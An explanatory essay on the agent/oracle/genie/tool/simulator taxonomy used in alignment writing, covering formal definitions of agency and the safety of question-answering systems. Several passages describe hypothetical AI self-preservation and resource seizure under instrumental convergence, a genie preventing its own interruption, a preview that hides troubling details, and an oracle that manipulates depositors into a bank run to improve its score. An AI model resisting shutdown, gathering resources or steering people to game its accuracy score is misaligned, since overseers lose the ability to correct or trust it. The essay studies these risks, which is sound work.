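# Tools, Agents, Oracles and Simulators: A Taxonomy of AI System Types and Its Use in Alignment Discussion

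## What are the types, and what tells them apart?

Writers on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, often sort these systems into types. An agent pursues a goal, an oracle answers questions, a genie carries out commands, a tool performs one task, and a simulator continues a process it has learned to model. Writers distinguish these types because they seem to carry different dangers. A system that only answers questions, for example, appears to have fewer ways to do harm than one that acts on its own initiative. Much of the field's older debate was about which type people should try to build first.

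Most of this vocabulary is older than the systems people now apply it to. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) described four types of machine far more intelligent than any human. Language models, which are programs trained to predict text, came later and turned out to be able to converse, write code and play characters. In September 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus published *Simulators*, an essay that compared four existing types, argued that language models fitted none of them, and added a fifth.

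### The five types

Janus gives each type a sentence or two, and the definitions here follow that list closely.

An agent is a system that chooses its actions for their expected effect on a goal. Janus's example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which picks moves by how likely they are to lead to a win.

An oracle is a system optimised to give true answers to questions, and it is not expected to do anything else. A genie acts in the world, like an agent, but after carrying out a command it waits for the next one, as an oracle waits for questions.

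A tool is a system optimised for one specific task, and it runs only when someone uses it. Janus's example is Google Maps.

A simulator is a model that is trained to predict how the processes in its data unfold and is run by feeding its predictions back in. A language model, for example, takes in some text and gives a probability for each possible next fragment. A program picks one fragment according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and gives the longer text back to the model. Repeating this a few hundred times produces a page. Anything that appears on the page, whether a character with ambitions or a thunderstorm, is a simulacrum (plural simulacra). A simulacrum differs from the simulator roughly as a falling stone differs from the law of gravity, so a model can produce a text that contains a scheming agent without being one itself.

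Janus had GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, complete the simulator entry from its name and the entries above it, to test whether the word "simulator" would call up the intended meaning. It did fairly well. In the completed entry, a simulator aims only at realism, though it may generate agents and oracles along the way. Janus remarked that this captured the purpose of a simulator but only hinted at its structure, meaning how it runs forward through time. The test is weak evidence, because the four earlier entries had already established a pattern of describing what a thing is optimised for and what it will not do, and a fluent continuation would have kept to that pattern for almost any noun. At best, the test shows that "simulator" is a good name, and it doesn't settle whether GPT is a simulator.

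### Bostrom's four castes

Bostrom divides AI systems into four "castes": oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools. Janus uses all of these names except "sovereign", Bostrom's term for a system that pursues broad, long-range goals without waiting for commands. Janus has "agent" instead, which is a broader category. Every sovereign is an agent, but so is AlphaGo, whose goals don't extend beyond the game of Go.

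Agents can also be found in more than one of Bostrom's castes. A genie is pursuing a goal while it carries out a command. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, pointed out in *Superintelligence 15* (2014) that even an oracle could be built either as a non-agent tool or as a rational agent whose only permitted action is to answer. She also wrote that an artificial office worker who did the job unprompted would count as a sovereign, and so would the reader, if the reader were artificial.

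Bostrom and janus also define some of the same terms differently. Bostrom defines an oracle by its job, which is answering questions, and he discusses at length how people might use an untrustworthy oracle whose answers serve some purpose of its own. Janus defines an oracle as a system optimised for truth, so that machine would be either a failed oracle or not an oracle at all. Bostrom's summary table describes a tool as a system "not designed to exhibit goal-directed behavior", which allows it to have very general abilities, whereas janus's tool has one specific task. A highly capable general-purpose planner that never acts on its plans would therefore count as a tool in Bostrom's sense but is hard to place in janus's list.

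Bostrom did not treat the castes as watertight. A pocket calculator is one of his examples of a very narrow oracle, and he immediately adds that such things are tools rather than agents. He also argues that the castes can stand in for one another:

- A genie that receives only questions behaves like an oracle.
- An oracle can supply step-by-step instructions for whatever a genie would have done, or even write the source code for a genie.
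- A sovereign whose final goal is to obey the commands people would have given a genie ends up acting like a genie.

Bostrom says the castes could ultimately bring about the same things but differ in which safety precautions fit them. Two such precautions are boxing, which confines a system so that it can affect the world only through a narrow channel, and domesticity, which gives it goals that limit the scope of its activities. An oracle allows both, a genie is harder to box but may still allow domesticity, and a sovereign allows neither. On this account, the word "oracle" describes a way of keeping a system under control, not how powerful the system is.

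Other lists divide AI systems differently. Arbital's *Strategic AGI typology*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, has four types of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with broad rather than specialised ability. One is an autonomous AGI that neither needs nor accepts further direction, which is close to Bostrom's sovereign. The others are a task-directed AGI, an oracle, and an agent that does not improve itself and whose component algorithms people understand. The list does not include tools. In Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, the task-directed type is Bostrom's genie with the added condition that each order must be limited enough in scope to be finished with a bounded amount of effort. For example, a system told to paint one car pink should paint one car and stop. The same entry treats oracles as a subtype of task-directed AGI, presumably because answering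 a question is also a limited order. Writers divide systems by whether their tasks are bounded if they are worried about runaway effort, or by their channels of influence if they are worried about confinement, so neither division establishes how many types there are.

### What is the system optimised for?

Janus's list distinguishes the types mainly by their optimisation target, which is what training or design selects for. A typical agent is optimised for reward, an oracle for true answers, a genie for the commanded result, a tool for task performance, and a simulator for predictive accuracy.

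A target is what the training process selects for, and the finished system does not necessarily pursue it. For example, training that selects for high scores can produce a program that scores highly, whether or not anything in the program represents the score and plans to raise it.

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which are large arrays of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers to produce a policy, a rule that takes in the current situation and gives probabilities for what to do or output next. Both Go programs and language models have policies, and the term doesn't imply that either has or lacks a goal.

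In reinforcement learning, the system tries different outputs and receives a score, called the reward. Training adjusts the system's parameters to make outputs that led to high scores more likely. The designer has to know how to score the task but not how to do it. This method suits Go well because the rules determine who won.

In self-supervised learning, the correct answers come from the data itself, so training needs no outside scores. For example, given the sentence "the flight leaves at noon", a model has to predict "flight" from "the", then "leaves" from "the flight", and so on. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the word that actually came next. The model's predictions don't change the text, whereas in reinforcement learning the system's actions can change what happens to it next, and training takes those consequences into account.

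A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, by self-supervised learning. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant or an agent. Companies typically train the model on examples of good replies first, then use reinforcement learning to reward replies that human raters prefer or that pass automatic checks. A post-trained model has therefore been optimised for more than one target, so it does not clearly fit any type in a list that gives each type a single target.

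In the entry for agents, Janus adds that reinforcement learning produces them by default. This is a claim about what happens in practice, and agents can be defined without it.

The word "agent" also has other meanings outside this taxonomy. In *Superintelligence 16*, the reading group's notes on tools, Grace warns that computer scientists use it for things other than machines with goals, such as a "simple reflex agent" that only reacts to what is in front of it. Today's software industry uses the word in yet another way. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) thinks of AI agents as "LLMs calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal", where an LLM is a large language model and the tools are things like a search engine or a program that runs code. Both "agent" and "tool" have different meanings here than in the taxonomy. Calling a system an agent in Willison's sense leaves open what, if anything,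 the underlying model is trying to do.

### Who specifies the route?

The types also differ in how much of the method for producing an output someone specifies in advance, and in who specifies it. Bostrom explains this well in his discussion of tools. In classical software, a programmer has to understand a task well enough to write the solution as a sequence of exact steps. Machine learning shifts part of that work to the machine. In a modest version of Bostrom's example, a spam filter, people design the filter and training only adjusts how much weight it gives to each telltale feature of a message. A more ambitious version finds new features itself. In the most extreme case, the programmer writes only a formal test of success, and the machine searches until it finds something that passes.

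Janus calls what the programmer gives up along that line "process specification" but never formally defines the term. The essay uses it to explain why "oracle" is a poor name for a language model, because people who think of a model as an oracle focus on asking the right question when they could be setting up a line of reasoning that leads to the answer. On that reading, process specification means setting the procedure or starting state that produces an output, rather than stating only the result wanted. For example, a recipe specifies how to make a dish, whereas "Make me something with aubergines" specifies only the result.

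A classical programmer specifies a process by writing its steps, while a person using a simulator writes a beginning and the model generates the later steps from regularities it learned in training. The definition covers both cases, which is a strength and perhaps also a sign that it is a bit loose.

Grace proposed a similar pair of axes for Bostrom's castes. Goal-directedness is the extent to which a system acts on a set of preferences, and oversight is the degree to which people have an ongoing say in what it does. She thought the two were roughly substitutes, because the more a person directs a machine, the less it has to direct itself. She gave one exception, an "autonomous tool", such as a program that continually reads scientific papers and writes accurate popular books, with nobody steering it and no outcome it is trying to reach. She admitted that the castes do not fit neatly on her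 axes either, with tools spread between two places. Oversight also differs from process specification. A genie that checks in every ten minutes is under close oversight, but its user may have specified only the result.

| Type | Optimisation target | What the user supplies | What is left to the system | Does it act unasked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Reward, or another measure of its goal | A goal, perhaps only once | Which actions to take, and when | Yes |
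| Oracle | True answers | A question | How to find the answer | No |
| Genie | The commanded result | A command | The means of carrying it out | No, it waits for the next command |
| Tool | Performance on one task | Inputs and settings | Calculation within a method its designers chose | No |
| Simulator | Predictive accuracy | A starting state, such as the opening of a text | Every later step, and so the ending | No, though a simulacrum may do so within the simulation |

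The rows are ideal types, and a real system can belong to two of them. *Agents, Tools, and Simulators*, a 2025 post, keeps three of the five types, and in the discussion under it one of its writers readily accepts that a system can be both a simulator and an agent. The last column is the least reliable, since it depends partly on how people set a system up. An oracle connected to a timer that sends it the same question every morning can seem, from the outside, to act unasked.

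### One journey, five systems

Suppose a traveller has to reach an airport by noon, and it is nine in the morning.

A traveller using a tool types in her address and the airport, and it computes a route. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described Google Maps this way in a 2012 passage that Grace reproduces in *Superintelligence 16*. The software considers several routes, scores each on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. If the traveller hates motorways, she changes a setting and gets another route. If she forgets to open the app, it does nothing, so she can miss her flight even though the tool works perfectly.

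She might ask an oracle which route is the most reliable. This question is too broad for the tool, because a good answer compares the train with the road and may depend on a strike or the size of her suitcase. The oracle works out which factors are relevant. Because it aims to answer truthfully, "None of them, you should have left at eight" would be a good reply. The oracle then leaves any action, such as calling a taxi, to her.

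A genie carries out a command, then stops and waits for the next one. If a passenger tells it "Get me to the airport by noon", it drives her there, and its task is done even if the airline has cancelled her flight. Her command specifies a result and a deadline but leaves out the speed limit, the other drivers and her own comfort. These omissions suggest why Bostrom advises that a genie should follow the intention behind a command rather than its literal wording.

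An agent with the goal of keeping her travel on schedule would have started the night before by finding the flight in her calendar, setting her alarm earlier and ordering a car. When an accident closed the motorway, it would have booked her on a later plane. It would have done all this without a new request. In Karnofsky's comparison, a tool like the app and an agent could use exactly the same calculation to find which action would score best on some measure. The tool then summarises the result for a person to consider, while the agent carries it out.

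A simulator can produce a character, or simulacrum, who tries hard to reach a goal, but nothing in the simulator's target favours the character reaching it. Given the opening "At nine she locked the front door, with three hours to get to the airport," a simulator might continue with a bus ride, roadworks and a long queue at security, and then have the gate close as the woman runs up to it. This may be a very good continuation, because people write many accounts of journeys that go wrong, and a model trained on those accounts has learned how they go.

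A real traveller could still get help from this system, but she would have to write the opening carefully. She might start with the notes of a careful travel planner, who lists the timetable, then the usual delays, then the margin each option leaves, and have the model continue them. The final recommendation would then have some reasoning behind it, because the process she specified puts the reasoning first, but it would also include any mistakes a realistic travel planner would make.

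## What makes a system an agent?

An agent chooses its actions for their expected effect on a goal. Many things have useful effects without acting to bring them about. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit, by contrast, would charge a different price if it knew that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

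People have tried for decades to turn this intuition into a definition. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) cites Wooldridge and Jennings's 1995 distinction between a weak and a stronger notion of agency. The weak notion requires a system to run autonomously, interact with other agents, respond to its surroundings and take the initiative towards goals. The stronger one adds human-like properties such as belief, intention and obligation. Even then, they complained that nobody could produce a definition that everyone accepted. *Comparison of terms related to agency*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, lists more than a dozen possible tests for agency and suggests trying them on humans, plants, bottle caps and a rocket's targeting system.

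### Why "it maximises something" is too weak

One popular test for agency is whether a system maximises a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to better outcomes. The test comes from what alignment writers call coherence arguments. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* summarises their conclusion: whatever you care about, you do best by giving things consistent numerical values and maximising the expected total. If this conclusion meant that every highly capable system was an agent, there would be little point in trying to build a highly capable tool or oracle instead.

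The alignment researcher Rohin Shah objected that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a creature that only twitches gets a perfect score if the utility function gives one point for each twitch it will actually make and nothing for anything else. An even simpler function gives every outcome a value of zero, which makes every behaviour optimal. So we can't infer whether a system has goals in the ordinary sense from the fact that it can be described as maximising something.

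*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. AI Impacts likewise argues for a "force" towards goal-directed behaviour, a weaker claim than that every capable system already has goals. Shah's argument therefore leaves open how likely capable systems are to become agents, but it does show that a definition of an agent needs a way to rule out goals that an observer has made up to fit the behaviour.

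### Comparing two explanations

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that it makes sense to treat something as having beliefs and desires when doing so helps to predict what it will do. He called this the intentional stance. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) turned the idea into a calculation. It describes a "device" by its rule for turning inputs into outputs, and an "agent" by the function it optimises. Any system can be described in either way, so the calculation compares how well the two descriptions predict the system's behaviour.

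A falling stone is better described as a device, because Newton's laws predict its path directly, while saying that it wants to reach the ground leaves the curve of that path unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, since the rule "switch on the heating when the room is too cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the chosen temperature". AlphaGo's policy network, the part that suggests moves, is much better described as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is short, whereas a mechanical description would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

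To make the comparison exact, Orseau and colleagues take a set of possible device rules and calculate the probability that the whole set, suitably weighted, gives to the observed behaviour. Call this $M_d$. They do the same for a set of possible goals, assuming an agent that usually takes the best action for its goal and sometimes slips, and call the result $M_g$. If the observer starts with even odds, then by Bayes' rule

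$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}.$$

They tested this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device rules could use only the triangle's last move and whatever was in the square ahead, and the possible goals were the four balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device description by more than a hundred million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent description by over 900 to one. They also favoured the agent description when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the 36 it needed, because simple reactions were unlikely to get it to a place so hard to reach.

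These odds depend heavily on which descriptions the experimenters allowed. If "patrol this circle" had been among the goals, the first triangle would have looked more like an agent. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call their definition relative to the observer. Kenton and colleagues raise two further problems. First, if a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, the description of its behaviour is already so short that citing a goal can hardly shorten it. Second, the method uses only a system's actual behaviour, so it could wrongly classify the rock in the pipe as an agent.

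### Would it act differently in a different world?

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

Their example is a mouse on the middle square of three. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose only 75% of the time and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. If it chooses left, its chance is 30%, so it should choose right. If someone starts putting the cheese on the left 90% of the time, a mouse that learns of this will switch to choosing left. It should also switch if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slides the wrong way 75% of the time, because choosing left is then the best way to end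 up on the right.

The mouse has to be able to find out about the change. If someone secretly moves the cheese once, the mouse has no chance to adapt, so we learn nothing from its failure to do so. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish what happens in a single round from the "mechanisms" that hold across rounds, such as how slippery the ice is. Their procedure is to change one mechanism at a time and look for decision rules that change in response.

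The procedure can also distinguish a goal from a means to it. Suppose the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. A mouse that wanted to reach the right-hand square only for the cheese will stop adjusting to the ice. If it keeps adjusting, being on that square was part of its goal.

A thermostat fails this test. Suppose a room is at 17 degrees, the thermostat is set to 20, and an electrician has rewired the heater so that it cools. The thermostat switches the heater on because the room is too cold. This makes the room colder, so the heater stays on. A person working the switch would soon notice and turn the heater off. Kenton and colleagues don't count the thermostat as an agent because its rule for responding to temperature stays the same when the effect of the switch is reversed.

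Kenton and colleagues then widen the system to include the people who designed the thermostat. If the designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues consider this an important insight because simple systems often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

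The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning. Retraining in a changed environment produces a different policy, so the training process counts as an agent. The finished policy generally doesn't, because its rule for choosing actions is now fixed. This is awkward for the taxonomy, whose standard example of an agent is AlphaGo. If the rules of Go changed so that the player with less territory won, AlphaGo's policy network would presumably keep choosing moves that gain territory until someone retrained it. So the network alone is an agent by Orseau and colleagues' definition but not by Kenton and colleagues' definition.

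Kenton and colleagues also use the test to check a safety argument. An earlier proposal aimed to stop recommendation systems from pushing users towards extreme views. It would train the system to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, so that the system would gain nothing from changing the real user's opinions. But a company would probably build that model from past clicks. If people began to react differently to recommendations, the click data would change, which would change the model and then the system's policy. So the system could still count, under the test, as influencing its users in a goal-directed way.

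### Measuring how much

Kenton and colleagues' test classifies a system as either an agent or not an agent. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) objects that the result can depend on how someone draws the causal diagram. In the mouse example, the procedure finds an agent only if the diagram has separate entries for mechanisms, although the diagrams with and without them describe essentially the same situation. The paper instead proposes measuring the degree of goal-directedness, using a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

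The calculation begins with a suspected goal, $U$. For each level of success at $U$ that a policy could reach, it finds the most random policy that reaches exactly that level. Using the most random one avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and its competence. The calculation then picks whichever of these policies best predicts what the system really does, and subtracts the score that blind guessing would get:

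$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log\pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, $\Pi_U$ is the family of policies that are as random as possible, $D$ ranges over the decisions, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information available when the system makes decision $D$, and $|D|$ is the number of options.

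A simpler mouse, with no ice, can tell where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives an 80% chance of going towards the cheese, and its average log probability is −0.50. Guessing between two options gives −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because MEG measures how unlikely it is that a system's performance is an accident, and always failing by accident is as unlikely as always succeeding.

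MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a small simulated world where the aim is to reach a goal region without being blown off a cliff. As they widened the region from one square to four, the best possible policy scored 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. They argue that the scores generally fell because success is weaker evidence that a system was trying when many policies would succeed, although the small rise at the end doesn't fit that explanation. When they instead searched for the best-fitting goal, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the official one explained its behavior better.

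MEG avoids the problem of the twitching creature only if the person using it chooses sensible goals, because almost any system with a fixed response to each situation gets the maximum score if goals can refer to its own actions. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would tell us little. A low score is also weak evidence that a system has no goals, since it might have one that nobody thought to check. And because MEG is based only on behaviour in familiar conditions, it can miss what Kenton and colleagues' test would detect when conditions change.

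### Does it depend on who is looking?

Each of these methods makes the observer choose something first, whether a set of descriptions, a set of causal variables or a set of possible goals. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is unavoidable. They start from a definition of agency with four conditions, and argue that each depends on a choice:

- An agent has a boundary. When a person holds a stick, an observer can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it.
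- It is the source of its own actions. A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it seems not to be, but the answer in general depends on which causes the observer includes. Kenton and colleagues say the same about their own test.
- It has a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. To rule this out, an observer needs some principle beyond the behaviour itself.
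- It adapts. A fixed policy gives different outputs in different situations, but its rule never changes, so whether it adapts depends on which changes count.

Abel and colleagues' argument is philosophical, and they say they have neither a formal definition of a frame nor a proof. Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that all frames are equally good. A car's speed also depends on a frame of reference, and police can still enforce speed limits. But nobody has exact rules for converting judgments about agency from one frame to another, as physics does for speed. Abel and colleagues suggest that people might choose frames by how well they predict or explain a system, which is close to Dennett's standard. That would give no reason to attribute a goal to the broken thermostat, because adding a goal to "it always says 20" predicts nothing new.

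In the taxonomy, "agent" describes a system within a stated boundary. A language model might not be an agent by itself but still be part of one if the boundary includes a program that runs it in a loop and carries out its outputs. People who disagree about whether such a product is an agent may simply have drawn different boundaries, which they could check by stating them. Redrawing the boundary doesn't make the product safer, though, because a combined system that can delete someone's files can still do so when we call the model only a component.

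### Why agents are the central worry

Alignment writers care which systems are agents largely because of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals. Kenton and colleagues mention two, self-preservation and resource acquisition, and cite Stephen Omohundro's 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*.

An extremely capable version of the agent that kept the traveller on schedule, with the sole goal that she catches her flights, would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't rebook her while it was off. More money would let it hold spare seats on later planes, and access to the airline's computers would also help. An agent with the goal of curing a disease or making as many paperclips as possible would also do better by staying switched on, and could also use money and computers. Nobody has to program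 a survival instinct into any of these systems, because an agent with an unfinished goal already has a reason to keep running.

This is why a harmless-sounding goal isn't very reassuring in a capable agent. The agent's means of pursuing that goal are dangerous because they bring it into conflict with people, who need many of the same resources and may want to switch it off.

For the argument to apply, an agent needs a goal that concerns future outcomes in the world. The twitching creature has no such goal, so it has no use for money. The agent must also be able to find and use these means. AlphaGo plans ahead to win, but it can only choose legal Go moves, and none of them buys more computers or disables an off switch. The worry is about agents with long-range goals, broad options and enough skill to plan how to use those options to reach their goals.

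MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect its goal only through certain intermediate variables, its maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) towards those variables is at least as high as its MEG towards the goal. They point out that an agent with a goal for next week must therefore also look goal-directed about tomorrow. In principle, someone could detect a drive for resources in advance, without knowing what the resources were for. But the result holds only if the intermediate variables cover every route to the goal, and money alone rarely does. An agent that wants a lot of money on some days and none on others might not look goal-directed about money at all.

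### Genies and sovereigns

Bostrom's genie and sovereign both act in the world, so instrumental convergence could apply to either. The genie seems safer because people can check its work between commands, but Bostrom thought the difference between the two was small, according to the summary of his chapter in *Superintelligence 15*.

Bostrom argued that an owner's ability to tell a genie to stop, or to undo what it has done, helps only with mild failures. If something has gone badly wrong and the genie's final goal has become finishing its first command, an order to stop is an obstacle to that goal. The genie would have the same reason as any other agent to prevent interruptions, at least until it had finished, and a powerful one could do irreversible damage while carrying out a single command.

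Another possible safeguard is a preview, in which the system describes what it is going to do and waits for approval. But designers could give this feature to a sovereign as well as a genie, so it doesn't distinguish them. Grace also doubts that a preview would help much. The future is too complicated to describe in full, so the system has to choose what to mention, and it will mention a troubling detail only if it suspects that people might object. If it has misunderstood what they value and doesn't know how, the preview may sound fine.

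Confining the genie doesn't preserve the distinction either. Bostrom suggested that anyone planning to confine a genie securely might do better to ask it for blueprints, which amounts to using an oracle. He also thought the types were harder to rank by safety than they appear, partly because so much depends on who commands a genie. A sovereign with well-chosen goals could refuse to help a tyrant, while an obedient genie would help anyone who controlled it. But choosing those goals well is difficult, since people may not get a chance to correct them.

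Grace adds that waiting for a person slows a genie down. Checking in once a day might make little difference, but a genie that needed someone to understand and approve every decision could become far too slow to compete with systems that don't need approval. Its owners would then have a reason to give it broader commands and check on it less often, and each such change would make it more like a sovereign.

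## Is a system safe if it only answers questions?

Much of the appeal of an oracle is that an owner who asks it for a machine's blueprints, rather than the finished machine, still gets to decide whether to build the machine. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined this approach.

Bostrom's 2014 book gives several further reasons to favor oracles. An oracle has less need to understand what people intend than a genie does, since a misread question usually produces a useless answer, while a misread command can cause damage. People might also be able to use an oracle they don't trust, because some answers, like the combination to a safe, are hard to find but easy to check. Owners could compare several oracles' answers to the same question, or build an oracle that handles only mathematics, gives only yes-or-no answers, or refuses to answer when it predicts that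 answering would be disastrous.

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion paper to *Thinking inside the box*, rates oracles as "strictly safer" than general AIs but not particularly safe. People can still fall for traps and social engineering in an oracle's answers, or come to depend on it.

An oracle can be dangerous even when it works perfectly. Bostrom thought that an oracle could give whoever controlled it a decisive advantage over everyone else, and that it offered little protection against foolish use. A correct answer to "How could I seize control of the country?" is dangerous because it would work. Narrowing the questions makes an oracle safer but less useful. Arbital's *Oracle* describes a system that safely reports whether a theorem has a proof in set theory, but says that nobody can see how to save the world with it.

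### Two meanings of "oracle"

Bostrom and janus define "oracle" differently, and earlier writers had already split in a similar way. In one sense, an oracle is a system confined to answering questions, like a prisoner whom guards question through a slot in the door. The prisoner may want anything at all, so any safety comes from his confinement. In the other sense, an oracle is a system whose goal is to answer correctly, like a librarian who cares only about getting facts right. Whether she is safe to consult depends on that goal, and she may not need to be confined.

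This caused much confusion in 2012, when Karnofsky proposed building "tool" AI. He wrote that the discussions of oracles he had seen were about a hostile AI trapped in a box, though he also knew of a version designed to want to answer helpfully. He meant his tool to be neither. Some readers objected that the helpful version was the standard meaning of "oracle" and that he had confused an oracle with any AI in a box. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whose views Karnofsky was criticising, used the word even more broadly. His *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* classed Karnofsky's tool as a kind of oracle, one that plans but does not modify itself. Arbital notes that some people similarly treat the study of oracles as the study of boxed oracles.

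The two meanings can describe the same machine, since an engineer can confine a system that is also designed to answer questions. But an argument for one kind of safety doesn't establish the other. For example, showing that the confinement has no leaks doesn't show that the system's answers are honest.

Yudkowsky had already criticized the librarian version in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008). He argued that an oracle needs goals to decide how to think, in reply to people who kept reinventing the idea and tended to say that it wouldn't need goals because it would just answer questions. Very few of a machine's possible outputs are good answers to a hard question, so something has to steer it towards them by choosing what to find out and which methods to try. When someone asks you the time and you say "7:30", you don't notice wanting anything, but you looked at a watch you bought for the purpose,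 using skills you picked up as an infant.

Instrumental convergence might also apply to an oracle if it is powerful enough. GreaterWrong's encyclopedia entry *Oracle AI* describes an oracle that turns all the matter around it into computers, killing everyone, so that it can answer more accurately. Yudkowsky's example is an oracle that fills the universe with tiny users asking tiny, easy questions.

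The argument shows that an oracle has to search for its answers, but not that it has to search for ways to get better at answering. A pocket calculator reliably finds the right answer among millions of wrong ones without trying to acquire more circuits. The worry applies to a system that also plans how to improve its answers, and the disagreement is largely about whether hard questions require such planning. Yudkowsky claimed only that building an oracle that behaved as people imagined was a large part of the whole problem of making AI safe, not that it was impossible.

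He also thought the obvious fix would fail. Suppose designers give the oracle an infinite penalty for affecting the world in any way except through its answers. The oracle can't avoid the penalty, because its hard drive has to spin, and a spinning drive exerts a tiny gravitational pull on everything nearby. Every option then carries the same infinite penalty, so the goal gives the oracle no basis for choosing among them. The designers could exempt small effects, but they would then have to define "small" in a way that a much cleverer system would apply as intended.

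### How a score for accuracy can cause a bank run

An oracle can have an incentive to influence people even if its only goal is accuracy and it never leaves its box. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example, simplified here. A newspaper's AI forecasts each week whether a certain bank will suffer a run, in which depositors rush to take out their money. If the newspaper prints a chance below 50%, readers stay calm and a run happens 10% of the time. If it prints 50% or higher, they panic and a run happens 99% of the time.

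Suppose the AI's designers score it by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Lower is better. If the printed chance is $p$ and the real chance is $q$, the expected loss is

$$L(p,q)=-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p).$$

In the newspaper's case, $q$ depends on $p$:

| Printed chance | Real chance of a run | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.325 |
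| 49% | 10% | 0.677 |
| 50% | 99% | 0.693 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.056 |

Printing 10% and printing 99% are both accurate, since each matches what happens after it is printed. But 99% has a much lower expected loss, so an oracle that picks its answer by expected score prints 99% and causes the run. This is a self-fulfilling prediction, one that comes true because someone announced it. The oracle hasn't lied, and anyone who checked its record would find it excellent.

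Log loss is usually a good way to reward honesty. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster who can't affect the outcome gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes. But even an honest forecaster loses points to uncertainty. If bank runs happen one week in ten, she will sometimes be surprised however well she understands banks. The newspaper's AI can reduce this uncertainty in a way that a weather forecaster can't, because it can frighten depositors into behaving more predictably.

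Here the oracle at least reports the true chance of the disaster it causes. In Oesterheld and colleagues' original version, the real chance of a run rises smoothly with the printed one:

$$f(p)=p-\tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

A forecast is accurate here only at 10%, 60% or 90%. These are called fixed points because printing one of them produces exactly that chance of a run. Under log loss, 10% and 90% score equally well, with an expected loss of 0.325 each. But an oracle can reduce its expected loss to about 0.252 by printing about 97%, which makes the real chance about 94%. The exaggeration makes the forecast slightly less accurate, but it lowers the expected loss overall by pushing depositors closer to certain panic. So this oracle causes the run and also overstates how likely it is.

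Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such misreporting is normal under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes. The forecast with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point, unless it is at an extreme such as 0% or 100%. This can happen even when the forecast's influence is dampened and only one accurate forecast exists. In their toy simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

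They also found a partial repair for yes-or-no questions. If there is a limit on how strongly the forecast influences events, designers can choose a scoring rule that brings the best-scoring forecast as close as they like to a fixed point. This is provably impossible for questions with three or more possible outcomes. The repair also wouldn't help in the simplified newspaper example, because 99% is already a fixed point. The depositors need an oracle that doesn't choose between a calm week and a bank run by which is easier to predict.

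### A predictor that learns only from the past

Suppose the newspaper instead trains its AI on 1,000 weekly records from before anyone published forecasts, 100 of which contain a run. The best forecast on these records is 10%. If the AI forecasts 99% during training, it can't cause a panic, because the weeks are already over. It is wrong about 900 of them, and its average loss is about 4.15, compared with 0.056 for the same forecast if it were published.

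This kind of training never scores the effects of an answer, so it doesn't reward the system for causing a run. Developers also train base models this way, but a base model isn't an oracle because it predicts text whether or not the text is true. Later safety plans such as Scientist AI, a proposed predictor without goals of its own, rely heavily on the same contrast.

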